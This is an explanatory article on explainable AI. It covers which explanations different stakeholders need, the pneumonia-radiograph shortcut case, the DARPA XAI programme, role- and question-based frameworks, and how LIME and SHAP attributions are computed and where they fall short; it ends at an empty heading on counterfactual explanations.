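# Which explanations AI systems owe to which users, and whether explanations help people find faults and stop using a faulty system

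## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what people want it for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. The abbreviation dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Early AI systems reasoned by explicit logical steps, and a trace of those steps could serve as the explanation. Most current systems learn from data instead, and they store what they learn as millions of numbers or more, which people cannot interpret just by reading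 them.

### A model that recognised the hospital

Suppose a hospital installs a model that scores chest radiographs for pneumonia. The model did well in testing, but during training it learned to use the small metal tag that technicians place in the corner of the image. The tags differ between hospitals, and some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, so an image with a tag from one of those hospitals gets a higher score.

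The case simplifies a real study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on images from both institutions and from a hospital network in Indiana. They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of its activity highlighted the metal tag.

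Several people might want such a model explained, each for a different reason. The engineer has to repair it, so she wants to know which parts of the image move the score across thousands of radiographs. The doctor wants to know why his patient's image scored high and whether to believe the score. The patient, who went home because of a low score and came back sicker, wants to know what happened and whether she has grounds for complaint. The regulator must decide whether other hospitals may use the model, so he wants evidence that it responds to disease in places where nobody has tried it yet, and a heat map of the doctor's one image would provide almost none.

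Some systems need no explanation, either because a bad output does little harm or because people have studied and validated the system well enough to trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. They argue that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that the builders could not write down everything they wanted from the system. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which an engineer can often quantify. The builders of the pneumonia model, for example, asked for good scores on test images. They also wanted the model's predictions to depend on the lungs, but nothing in the training procedure required that.

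### Models that people can read, and models that need a second method

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer has tuned until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 parameters and produced a score for each radiograph. Martens and colleagues stress that the model is only one part of the system, which also contains the rules that turn predictions into actions. If the hospital sends home everyone below a certain score, the answer to the patient's question may lie in that threshold rather than in the network.

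Some models are simple enough to read. A short decision tree might check fever, then oxygen level, then age, and a doctor can follow the branches to the answer. A network with seven million parameters needs a second method to explain it, called post hoc because it is applied after training. One of the best known, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe both approaches and note that opaque models often predict better, although readable ones can match them where the data are well structured and the features meaningful. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticises review papers for not clearly separating the two approaches.

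Someone who reads the tree sees the thing that made the prediction, while a LIME explanation is another algorithm's approximation, which can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output; Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call it correctness. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it. A heat map that highlighted the lungs when the score came from the tag would also be unfaithful, and the doctor would have no way to check.

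Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the high score of this morning's patient. A global explanation accounts for behaviour over many inputs, such as the model's higher scores for images from one hospital, whatever the lungs look like. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people who need to justify a specific decision want local explanations, and that people looking for bias want global ones. One heat map that highlights the tag in the corner could be a fluke, and it takes many to show that the model regularly relies on the tag.

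### Errors and faults, overrides and withdrawal

An error is a single wrong output, such as a high pneumonia score for a patient with clear lungs. A fault is a defect that makes the system wrong, or right for bad reasons, across a class of cases. Relying on the hospital tag is a fault. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

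A model can have a serious fault yet make few noticeable errors. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A rule that scored patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test images.

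Such a number follows from the counts in the full dataset. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. So in 73% of random pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly using only the hospital. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half a success. The total is roughly 0.86.

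The network that learned from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 in Indiana. Some of its pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. The Indiana score is imprecise because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, but a further experiment points the same way. The researchers built five training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. Across all five sets, the better a network scored on images from its own hospitals, the worse it scored in Indiana.

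Cutting the tag out of the images might not have fixed the problem. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. An explanation that pointed only to the tag would therefore have been true but badly incomplete.

Testing a system at another hospital does not always expose a fault of this kind. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predicted odds of disease. But other irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, carried over from one dataset to the other, so even the remaining performance was partly spurious.

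A person can override a single output or withdraw the system from some or all of its uses. A doctor overrides a model when he sees clear lungs, disregards the model's high score and sends the patient home. A hospital withdraws the model when it stops using it for portable radiographs or switches it off. An override deals with one error but leaves the fault in place for the next patient. If the fault mostly produces right answers, doctors will find little to override.

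### Four results that explanations are meant to produce

Researchers tend to measure satisfaction first, which is the user's own rating of an explanation as clear, sufficient or useful. Understanding is a grasp of how the model behaves. Researchers commonly test it with forward simulation, in which a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Fault detection means discovering defects like the hospital tag. An explanation can produce any one of these results without the others, so one that users find clear may not help them understand the model.

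AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which stand-in users did a simplified version of the task of matching scientific papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed that the highlights helped, but they made statistically worse decisions.

Understanding a model is also not always enough to make a good decision. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* mentions a study in which radiologists saw example images that an algorithm had selected to teach them how a model detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the model's output better than the patient's condition. Similarly, an engineer who knows all about the hospital tag can't tell from that knowledge alone whether today's high score is right.

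Users can rely on an AI system appropriately without any explanation if they can check its answers. A doctor who reads each radiograph before looking at the model's score, and follows the model only when the lungs support that score, may accept and reject its outputs when she should without knowing anything about how it works. But she may never find the tag. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help with decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's recommendation, and it deliberately leaves debugging and auditing outside the argument.

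An auditor who runs the pneumonia model on the Indiana images and sees the AUC fall from 0.931 to 0.815 has good reason to suspect a fault, even without an explanation or any idea of the cause. Users might well rate a heat map with a bright spot in an empty corner as confusing, but it could still be very useful to an engineer looking for a fault. However, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that such a map would help someone who did not already know what to look for.

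### DARPA's programme

A research programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided an influential statement of the expectation that one result leads to the next. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create AI systems that end users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Their examples of users are an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Such users should learn why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct it. Eleven teams built systems, and another worked on the psychology of explanation.

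In the programme's model, the system gives the user a recommendation and an explanation, and the user can rate the explanation for clarity and usefulness. The explanation then contributes to the user's mental model, her understanding of how the system works, which evaluators can test for accuracy. A good mental model should improve performance on the task and lead to appropriate trust, though Gunning and Aha allow for the opposite in both cases. They planned to test this by comparing users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and users of a conventional system that could not explain its outputs. Identifying and correcting the system's errors is the last item on their list of measures, labelled "extra credit".

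The programme ran for four years from 2017. In a retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported that no universal solution had emerged, because different users need different explanations, and that developing a computational model of how people explain had proved too ambitious. Some teams found that training a system to produce explanations could improve its predictions, although the programme had assumed that explainability reduces predictive performance.

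Around 12,700 people took part in the user studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. He gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much to rely on these findings. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the developer teams, report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people formed "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems and often held on to them. This is a problem because DARPA expected performance and trust to follow from users' mental models.

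### Three levels of evaluation

The value of a finding about explanations depends on who took part in the study and what they had to do. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on a real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of explanations, and the researcher checks whether they identify more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know, as a baseline, how well explanations from other people help with the same task. These studies are slow and expensive, but they give the most direct evidence.

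Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The AIhub study is of this kind, so its result may not apply to experienced conference organisers.

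In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers test a method without human participants by scoring it on a measurable proxy for a good explanation, such as how few features the explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model, and acceptable when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Faithfulness scores are proxies of this type. Baer and colleagues observe that most machine learning work on explanations relies on such scores and that user studies are comparatively rare. In their own experiment, making explanations more correct improved people's predictions of a simulated AI at some levels of correctness and made no clear difference at others, so a better score does not guarantee that people understand the system better.

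In a functionally-grounded study of the pneumonia model, researchers might compute how often the heat map covers the tag when the score depended on the tag. In a human-grounded study, they might ask students to guess the model's scores from the heat maps. In an application-grounded study, radiologists would work with the model for some weeks, and the researchers would record whether any of them reported a problem with it.

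## Matching the explanation to the person and the purpose

The engineer, the doctor, the patient and the regulator each wanted something different from the pneumonia model. Researchers have proposed several ways to work out in advance which explanation a person needs. The simplest are based on the person's role, and more refined ones on what the person knows, is trying to achieve or asks.

A loan model is a convenient case for comparing them because the people involved have opposing interests. Suppose a lender trains a model on past borrowers' records. For each new applicant, the model estimates the probability of default (failure to repay), and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%.

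### Lists of roles

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They define six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators, such as the lender's staff who deal with customers, enter the inputs and receive the outputs. Executors, such as the senior employees who set the lending rules, make decisions that the outputs inform. Decision subjects, such as the applicant, are affected by those decisions. Data subjects, such as earlier applicants, are the people whose personal data went into training. Examiners, such as the financial regulator's staff, audit or investigate the system.

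People in each role have typical goals. Creators want to improve the system. Operators want to be sure they have asked it the right question and can answer the executor's queries about the result. The applicant may want to challenge the refusal or learn how to get a lower risk score next time. An examiner investigating last year's refusal needs the explanation the system would have given then, which is hard to reproduce if the model has kept learning.

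Past borrowers never see the model's outputs, so they can only use information about its training data and inner workings, which Tomsett and colleagues call transparency. A past borrower might ask the lender to delete her data and want to know how that would change the model. If the model compares each new case directly with stored records, deleting hers changes it immediately, but a neural network stays the same until somebody retrains it.

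Some of these goals conflict. The applicant wants to know what would lower her score, while the lender worries that applicants who know too much will game the model. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the system's owner ultimately decides how much each role gets to see. So we can use a list of roles to identify what the applicant needs, but the list doesn't give her a right to it.

In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), the same five researchers sort people by motive instead. They describe four communities: developers who build applications, theorists who study how neural networks work, ethicists who care about fairness and accountability, and users. Developers and theorists mostly want to know whether the system was built correctly, which software engineers call verification, and tend to prefer explanations that draw on the model's internal states.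 Users and ethicists care more about whether it is the right system, which is called validation. The researchers think post hoc explanations suit this second group better, especially explanations that show similar examples. They admit that this risks overgeneralising.

They also suggest that one explanation could serve everybody if it had layers. For a wildlife monitor that labels a photograph "gorilla", the bottom layer would be a heat map based on the model's internal states. The middle layer would name the gorilla features that the heat map covers, and the top layer would show that the system does not label photographs of people as gorillas. Developers would mainly look at the heat map, while ethicists would mainly look at the photographs of people.

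Their user community is too broad a category to help anyone choose an explanation. In their example of an insurer's pricing tool, it includes the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the clients who pay the prices. The six roles separate these people but can be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the executor of a treatment decision. A driver who follows a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision subject at once.

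### Knowledge and goals

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects to classifying users by role because roles mix up what a person knows with what she needs. Lists of roles usually assign the need to debug a model to engineers, because engineers know how to do it, but a patient or an activist may also want to find the model's mistakes. People also learn while their role stays the same, so a loan officer in her third year with a model may need a different explanation from the one she needed in her first week.

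Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. They divide knowledge into formal knowledge, which comes from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge, which is skill with tools, and personal knowledge, which comes from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social setting. An applicant whom several banks have turned down has personal knowledge of lending that the engineer lacks. In the pneumonia example, a technician who places metal tags on X-ray images every day would immediately recognise one in a heat map, even if she had never heard of a neural network.

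Needs have three levels in this scheme. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Below them are seven objectives:

- debugging or improving the model
- checking that it complies with rules
- deciding how to act on its output
- justifying an action to someone else
- finding out how the system uses one's data
- learning about the subject
- contesting a decision

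The bottom level consists of five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or detecting discriminatory behaviour. A task can serve several objectives. For example, an applicant contesting her refusal and a manager deciding whether to act on the model's scores both need to detect discrimination.

To check that the scheme could describe existing research, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two of them coding each paper. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Practical skill with machine learning tools appeared in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the social setting in 4. Debugging appeared in 21, contesting a decision in 7, and finding out how a system uses one's data in 6. The papers that discussed contesting or data use mostly gave legal arguments for these needs and offered no methods for meeting them.

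The literature had neglected the applicant, at least in this sample. The researchers chose the papers themselves and left out those that introduced a method without discussing its users. Their coding is good evidence that the vocabulary covers what people write about, but it doesn't help anyone decide which explanation to give the applicant.

### Questions

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) comes closer to that decision by treating an explanation as the answer to a question. It groups questions that people might ask about an AI system into nine categories and links the categories to methods that could answer them. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a fuller guide for designers.

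"How does the model work?" calls for a global explanation, such as a ranking of features by overall importance or a simple decision tree that approximates the model. "Why did it give this score?" calls for a local one, such as a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed, or a set of similar cases with the same result. "Why not a different result?" and "How to be that?" (how to get a different prediction) call for a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Questions about performance need accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction and a description of the model's limitations. For questions about output, the guide recommends documenting what the output covers and how to use it. The remaining categories are what would happen if an input changed, what could change without altering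 the prediction, and what data the model learned from.

For the 2020 study, the researchers interviewed 20 designers and similar staff who worked on AI products at IBM. They collected 170 questions that users ask, and the question bank's categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, 22 were about a particular product's content, and the rest included questions about how a system changes over time and how other people have experienced it. The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top and repeatedly ranked performance questions at the bottom, which surprised the researchers.

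The designers also found that existing methods were better for answering "why" than "why not". One complained that LIME could attribute a forecast of poor sales to a pair of trousers being boot cut, but didn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold. Users' next steps could also depend on the explanation. A designer of a supply chain tool said that if bad weather is delaying a shipment, the manager can do nothing, but if the cause is minor, a phone call might fix it.

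The guide was tried out on a model that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions.

Liao and colleagues asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about an AI system that predicts patients' risk, and collected 54 questions. One participant asked 12 of them. She first asked why a patient was at risk, then what change in care might reduce the risk. Finally, she asked about the model and the patients in its training data, so that she could tell when to rely on her own experience instead. Even one person in one role may need several kinds of explanation within an hour.

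People can also ask the same question for different reasons. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to reapply or to complain, and each purpose needs a different answer. Liao and colleagues tell designers to ask people why they want to know and what a good answer would look like.

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) start from such purposes in *EUCA*, including deciding how far to trust a system, detecting bias, resolving a disagreement with it, learning from it and improving the outcome it predicts. Someone selling a house may want to know what would raise its predicted price, whereas an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from her own valuation. The researchers chose 12 forms of explanation that require no technical knowledge, made cards of them for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education, and had 32 laypeople select and sort the cards. They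 criticise the question bank because nobody had shown that the methods it recommends answer users' questions. Their own study recorded which explanations participants chose, but a person can choose one that turns out not to help her.

### From information to a satisfied demand

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer and colleagues, 2021) describes how an explanation is supposed to help. A method produces information about the system, the information changes a person's understanding, and her new understanding may or may not satisfy her demand. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists the people in this model as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) counts 28 demands in it, including fairness, performance and confidence.

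*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, adopts Langer and colleagues' distinction between the substantial and epistemic sides of a demand. An applicant who demands fairness wants the model to be fair (the substantial side) and wants to be able to tell whether it is (the epistemic side). An explanation can satisfy the epistemic side by showing her that the model is unfair, without making the model any fairer.

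In this chain, the step from method to information fails if the method describes the model inaccurately. The step from information to understanding fails if the person lacks the time or background to take the information in, or reads into it something she already believed. The last step fails if something other than a lack of understanding stood in her way. For example, a clearer explanation won't satisfy the applicant if she knows exactly why the lender refused her and thinks the rule is wrong.

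The substantial side also requires someone to act. An applicant who discovers that the model is unfair can complain, but only the lender can repair it or switch it off.

### Whether an explanation can be good in itself

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2021) offers a philosophical basis for connecting the questions people ask about a system with their roles. Zednik borrows from the vision scientist David Marr, who proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why that suits its surroundings, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the machinery each step happens. Zednik argues that creators, who have to change the system, ask how and where, while people outside the engineering team mostly ask what and why.

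The loan model turns applications into probabilities of default, which answers the "what" question. Part of the answer to "why" is that borrowers with large debts defaulted more often in the lender's records. The answer to "how" describes the steps of the calculation, and the answer to "where" identifies the parameters that carry them out. These levels classify questions well, but they classify the people who ask them less reliably. An examiner who suspects that the lender has disguised a forbidden feature may have to ask how the model computes its scores, just as an engineer would.

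Buchholz (2023) argues in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a method of explanation is suitable if it is a good means to someone's goal, given who she is and what she wants explained. People want explanations so that they can do something, and what they need to know depends on what they want to do and what they already know. The same information can therefore be right for one person and useless to another, so it seems pointless to ask whether it is a good explanation in general. "You would have got the loan if you owed £3,000 less" is a good explanation for an applicant who wants to reapply but a poor one for an examiner who has to assess thousands of decisions.

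One objection is that an explanation should at least be true of the model, whatever anyone wants it for. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) sets the field the tasks of ensuring that the simplified model used as an explanation fits the original and that its intended users can easily understand it. If every purpose requires faithfulness to the original model, then faithfulness looks like a general standard.

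Most purposes do require a faithful explanation. An engineer with an unfaithful feature attribution will repair the wrong thing, and an applicant with one will contest the wrong reason for the decision. But some purposes require less faithfulness than others. If an applicant wants to reapply, the explanation has to be right about how one change to her application would affect the decision, but it can leave out everything else about the model.

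The harder case is a doctor who wants only to diagnose the patient in front of him. Suppose the pneumonia model gives a high score because of the metal tag, while an unfaithful heat map highlights a faint shadow in the lung that he had overlooked. He looks again and recognises pneumonia. The heat map misrepresented the model, but it helped him by pointing to evidence about the patient that he could check for himself. He would be worse off if he concluded from it that the model reads lungs well. So the objection holds for every purpose that depends on knowing how the model behaves, including deciding whether to keep using it.

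The means-end account has a bigger difficulty with bad purposes. Suresh and colleagues found the goal of persuading the user in their 58 papers, but left it out of their scheme because companies impose that need on people. A lender who wants applicants to accept refusals quietly might do best with a plausible falsehood. Judged only as a means to that end, the falsehood would be a good explanation. To reject it, the account needs a further principle about whose purposes count, such as the applicant's right to contest the decision.

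### People who change roles

Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems to find out what they wanted. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. At least 16 of the participants had worked in more than one role. For example, several developers had also been end users, and sometimes answered as end users.

Needs did not divide by role either. Lawyers and contracting staff wanted similar explanations, and end users and policy analysts both needed to know about edge cases, the unusual inputs on which a system is likely to go wrong. Eleven participants described situations where they or others would need the technical details, although designers often assume that only engineers want them. Only about half of the participants expressed interest in explanations at all, and some of the others were content to trust a developer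 they knew.

Those who did want to understand a system often wanted to know how it fails and misleads as much as how it works. They asked what data it had learned from and whether those data resembled the cases they would give it. They also wanted to try it on different inputs and talk to the people who built it. They mentioned how a system works in general more often than why it made a particular decision, whereas most explanation systems the researchers knew of explained single decisions.

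This seems to contradict the IBM designers, who ranked performance last, but they were mainly reluctant to show users accuracy percentages and confidence scores, which they considered hard to interpret and act on. Many said that performance information should help users understand the system's limitations. A loan officer can do little with knowing that a model is 91% accurate, but if she knows that it often goes wrong for people who have recently moved to the country, she can check those applications herself.

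The interviews are evidence against assigning one fixed explanation to each role. They are weaker evidence about loan applicants or patients, because every participant had a postgraduate degree and worked with such systems professionally. What people say they want may also differ from what would help them. Roles still matter, because they determine what a person can do with an explanation. The engineer can retrain the model and the regulator can demand the lender's records, while the applicant can only reapply, complain or go elsewhere.

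### One loan model, five people

Suppose a faulty loan model has learned to treat telephone applications as riskier, even when the applicants' finances are the same, because the lender's training data included many defaulters from a badly run telephone sales campaign. The model estimates a 26% probability of default for one applicant who applied by telephone. The estimate would have been 18% if she had either owed £3,000 less or applied online with the same debts.

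The table gives one purpose for each person, but any of them could have others.

| Person | Purpose | Question | Suitable explanation | Observable test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find and repair faults | Which features move the scores, and should they? | A global ranking of features, with pairs of applications that differ in one feature | She finds the telephone effect, and after her repair the scores of such pairs match |
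| Loan officer | Decide which scores to question | Why this score, and is the model reliable for this kind of applicant? | A feature attribution for the case, with a list of known weaknesses | She questions more of the wrong scores and no more of the right ones |
| Credit manager | Decide whether to keep using the model | For which applicants does it go wrong? | Error rates for different groups and ways of applying, with examples | He withdraws it for telephone applications and keeps it where it works |
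| Applicant | Get a loan or contest the refusal | What would have to be different? | Counterfactuals, including changes that should not matter | She makes a change and gets the loan, or her complaint identifies the fault |
| Examiner | Check that the lender treats people lawfully | Do similar applicants get similar results? | Records of past decisions and their reasons, and a way to test altered applications | He finds violations that researchers have planted in a copy of the model, and reports none in a clean copy |

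The applicant's row shows that her role alone doesn't determine which explanation she needs. Both counterfactuals are true of the model. She can use the one about her debts if she wants a loan next month, but she needs the one about the telephone to contest the refusal. A lender who shows only changes that applicants can make to their finances will never give her the second one. She could follow the advice about her debts, get her loan and remain unaware of the fault.

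None of the tests measures whether the person liked the explanation. Some of the results also depend on things other than the explanation. The credit manager may understand the fault and still use the model because he has no replacement, so a researcher would have to record what he understood separately from what he did.

### Whether matching predicts what works

A framework is worth using if it can predict, before anyone runs a study, which explanation will help which person. The work behind these frameworks mostly supports the weaker claim that they describe people's needs well. Tomsett and colleagues call their model a first draft and illustrate it with six scenarios. Suresh and colleagues used their coding to test whether their categories fit the literature. Liao and colleagues built their guide from surveys of methods and feedback from five data scientists and XAI researchers, and present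 it only as a suggestion. Hoffman and colleagues call many of the earlier proposals for matching groups to explanations speculative, and base their own recommendations on interviews.

Companies have nonetheless begun to build on the idea. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration of a loan system with separate interfaces for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist. The demonstration shows what tailored explanations could look like, but it does not test whether each person does better with her own interface than with someone else's.

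Some evidence suggests that the choice of explanation matters. Liao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dodge and colleagues compared how well several popular types of explanation helped people judge whether a model is fair. They found that no single type was best in every case. This is a reason to look for a matching rule, but it does not show that any existing rule is correct. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) called for research into which methods best support each purpose and which are unsuitable.

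Researchers could test the framework directly by swapping the explanations in two rows of the table. They would give some engineers the global ranking and others the counterfactuals, do the same with applicants, and measure how many engineers found the telephone effect and how many applicants made a change that got them the loan. If the framework is right, engineers will do better with the ranking and applicants with the counterfactuals. If both groups did better with the same explanation, the lender could give it to everyone.

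## What each kind of explanation computes and which question it can answer

An explanation can only help someone if the calculation behind it answers their question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean. A mean reduces thousands of incomes to one number, and a feature attribution reduces a model with millions of parameters to a few scores. Economists know what they can and can't learn from a mean, but Bordt and colleagues complain that researchers often publish an explanation method without saying which question its output answers.

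A smaller loan model makes the calculations easier to follow. It has two inputs, income and debt, and gives a score between 0 and 1. The lender approves applications that score at least 0.50. One applicant earns £40,000, owes £12,000 and scores 0.45, so the lender refuses her.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any classifier by running the model, without access to its internals. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts whether a message comes from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism.

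LIME first represents the message as a list of its words. It makes many copies, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Copies that still resemble the original get more weight. LIME then picks a small number of words and finds the linear formula g, with one coefficient per word, that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the formula's output and π(z) is the copy's weight. The user sees the chosen words, with a bar for each coefficient and a colour for the class it supports.

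The newsgroup classifier correctly classified 94% of the messages it had not trained on. But LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. An engineer who sees this knows she has to clean the data.

LIME can only describe a model in terms of the parts of the input it deletes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which nobody could discover by greying out patches of the image. The result also depends on how far the copies stray from the original. Suppose a model's score is the same for all debts between £28,000 and £32,000 and drops sharply above that. For someone who owes £30,000, LIME gives debt a coefficient of zero if the copies stay within £1,000 of that amount, but a negative one if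 they range within £5,000. LIME draws the copies at random, so its explanations can differ between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among cooperating players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and the base value, which is the model's average score without any information about her.

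To work out a score with only her income known, SHAP keeps her income and averages the model's output over possible debts. Suppose the four results are:

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.45 |

Income's contribution depends on the order in which the model is given the features. Income raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70 (+0.20) if it comes first and from 0.40 to 0.45 (+0.05) if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average change over both orders, so income receives +0.125. Debt changes the score by −0.10 if it comes first and by −0.25 if it comes second, so it receives −0.175. The two values sum to −0.05, the difference between her score and the base value.

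With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average score when the model is given only those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half.

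Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only this rule satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must receive zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more or the same amount.

The calculation takes much longer as features are added, because 20 features already have more than a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast for large numbers of features. In practice SHAP approximates them, often by treating the features as independent. The program may then score an applicant with a nurse's salary and a property developer's debts. No such applicant appears in the training data, so the model's output for her may be meaningless.

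### What the applicant cannot learn from her attribution

The scores of +0.125 and −0.175 come from comparing the applicant with other applicants, so they don't show how changing her own application would affect the result. She can't conclude from them that paying off some debt or earning more would help. If she owed less than most people, debt might receive a positive score, but that wouldn't mean she should borrow more.

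Suppose nobody in the data SHAP uses for its averages earns between £40,000 and £45,000. Two lenders could then have models that differ only for incomes in that range, where one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. All four results in the table and the attributions would be the same for both models. But a pay rise of £2,000 would help her with one lender and hurt her with the other.

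Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the model does. If the model can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better-than-random guess about whether raising a feature will raise the output, nor can it reliably show whether the feature matters near the input being explained. They cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

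Despite the theorem, SHAP does identify the effect of each feature in some models, such as linear ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They suggest changing the feature and running the model again, which answers the applicant's question more directly.

An engineer can still use SHAP to find features to examine more closely. Bordt and colleagues think such methods will mostly help experts, because using them correctly takes training. They also warn against assuming that a model is fair because a protected feature, such as race, receives a score of zero. An examiner checking whether a model is fair should measure its fairness directly.

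### Counterfactual explanations

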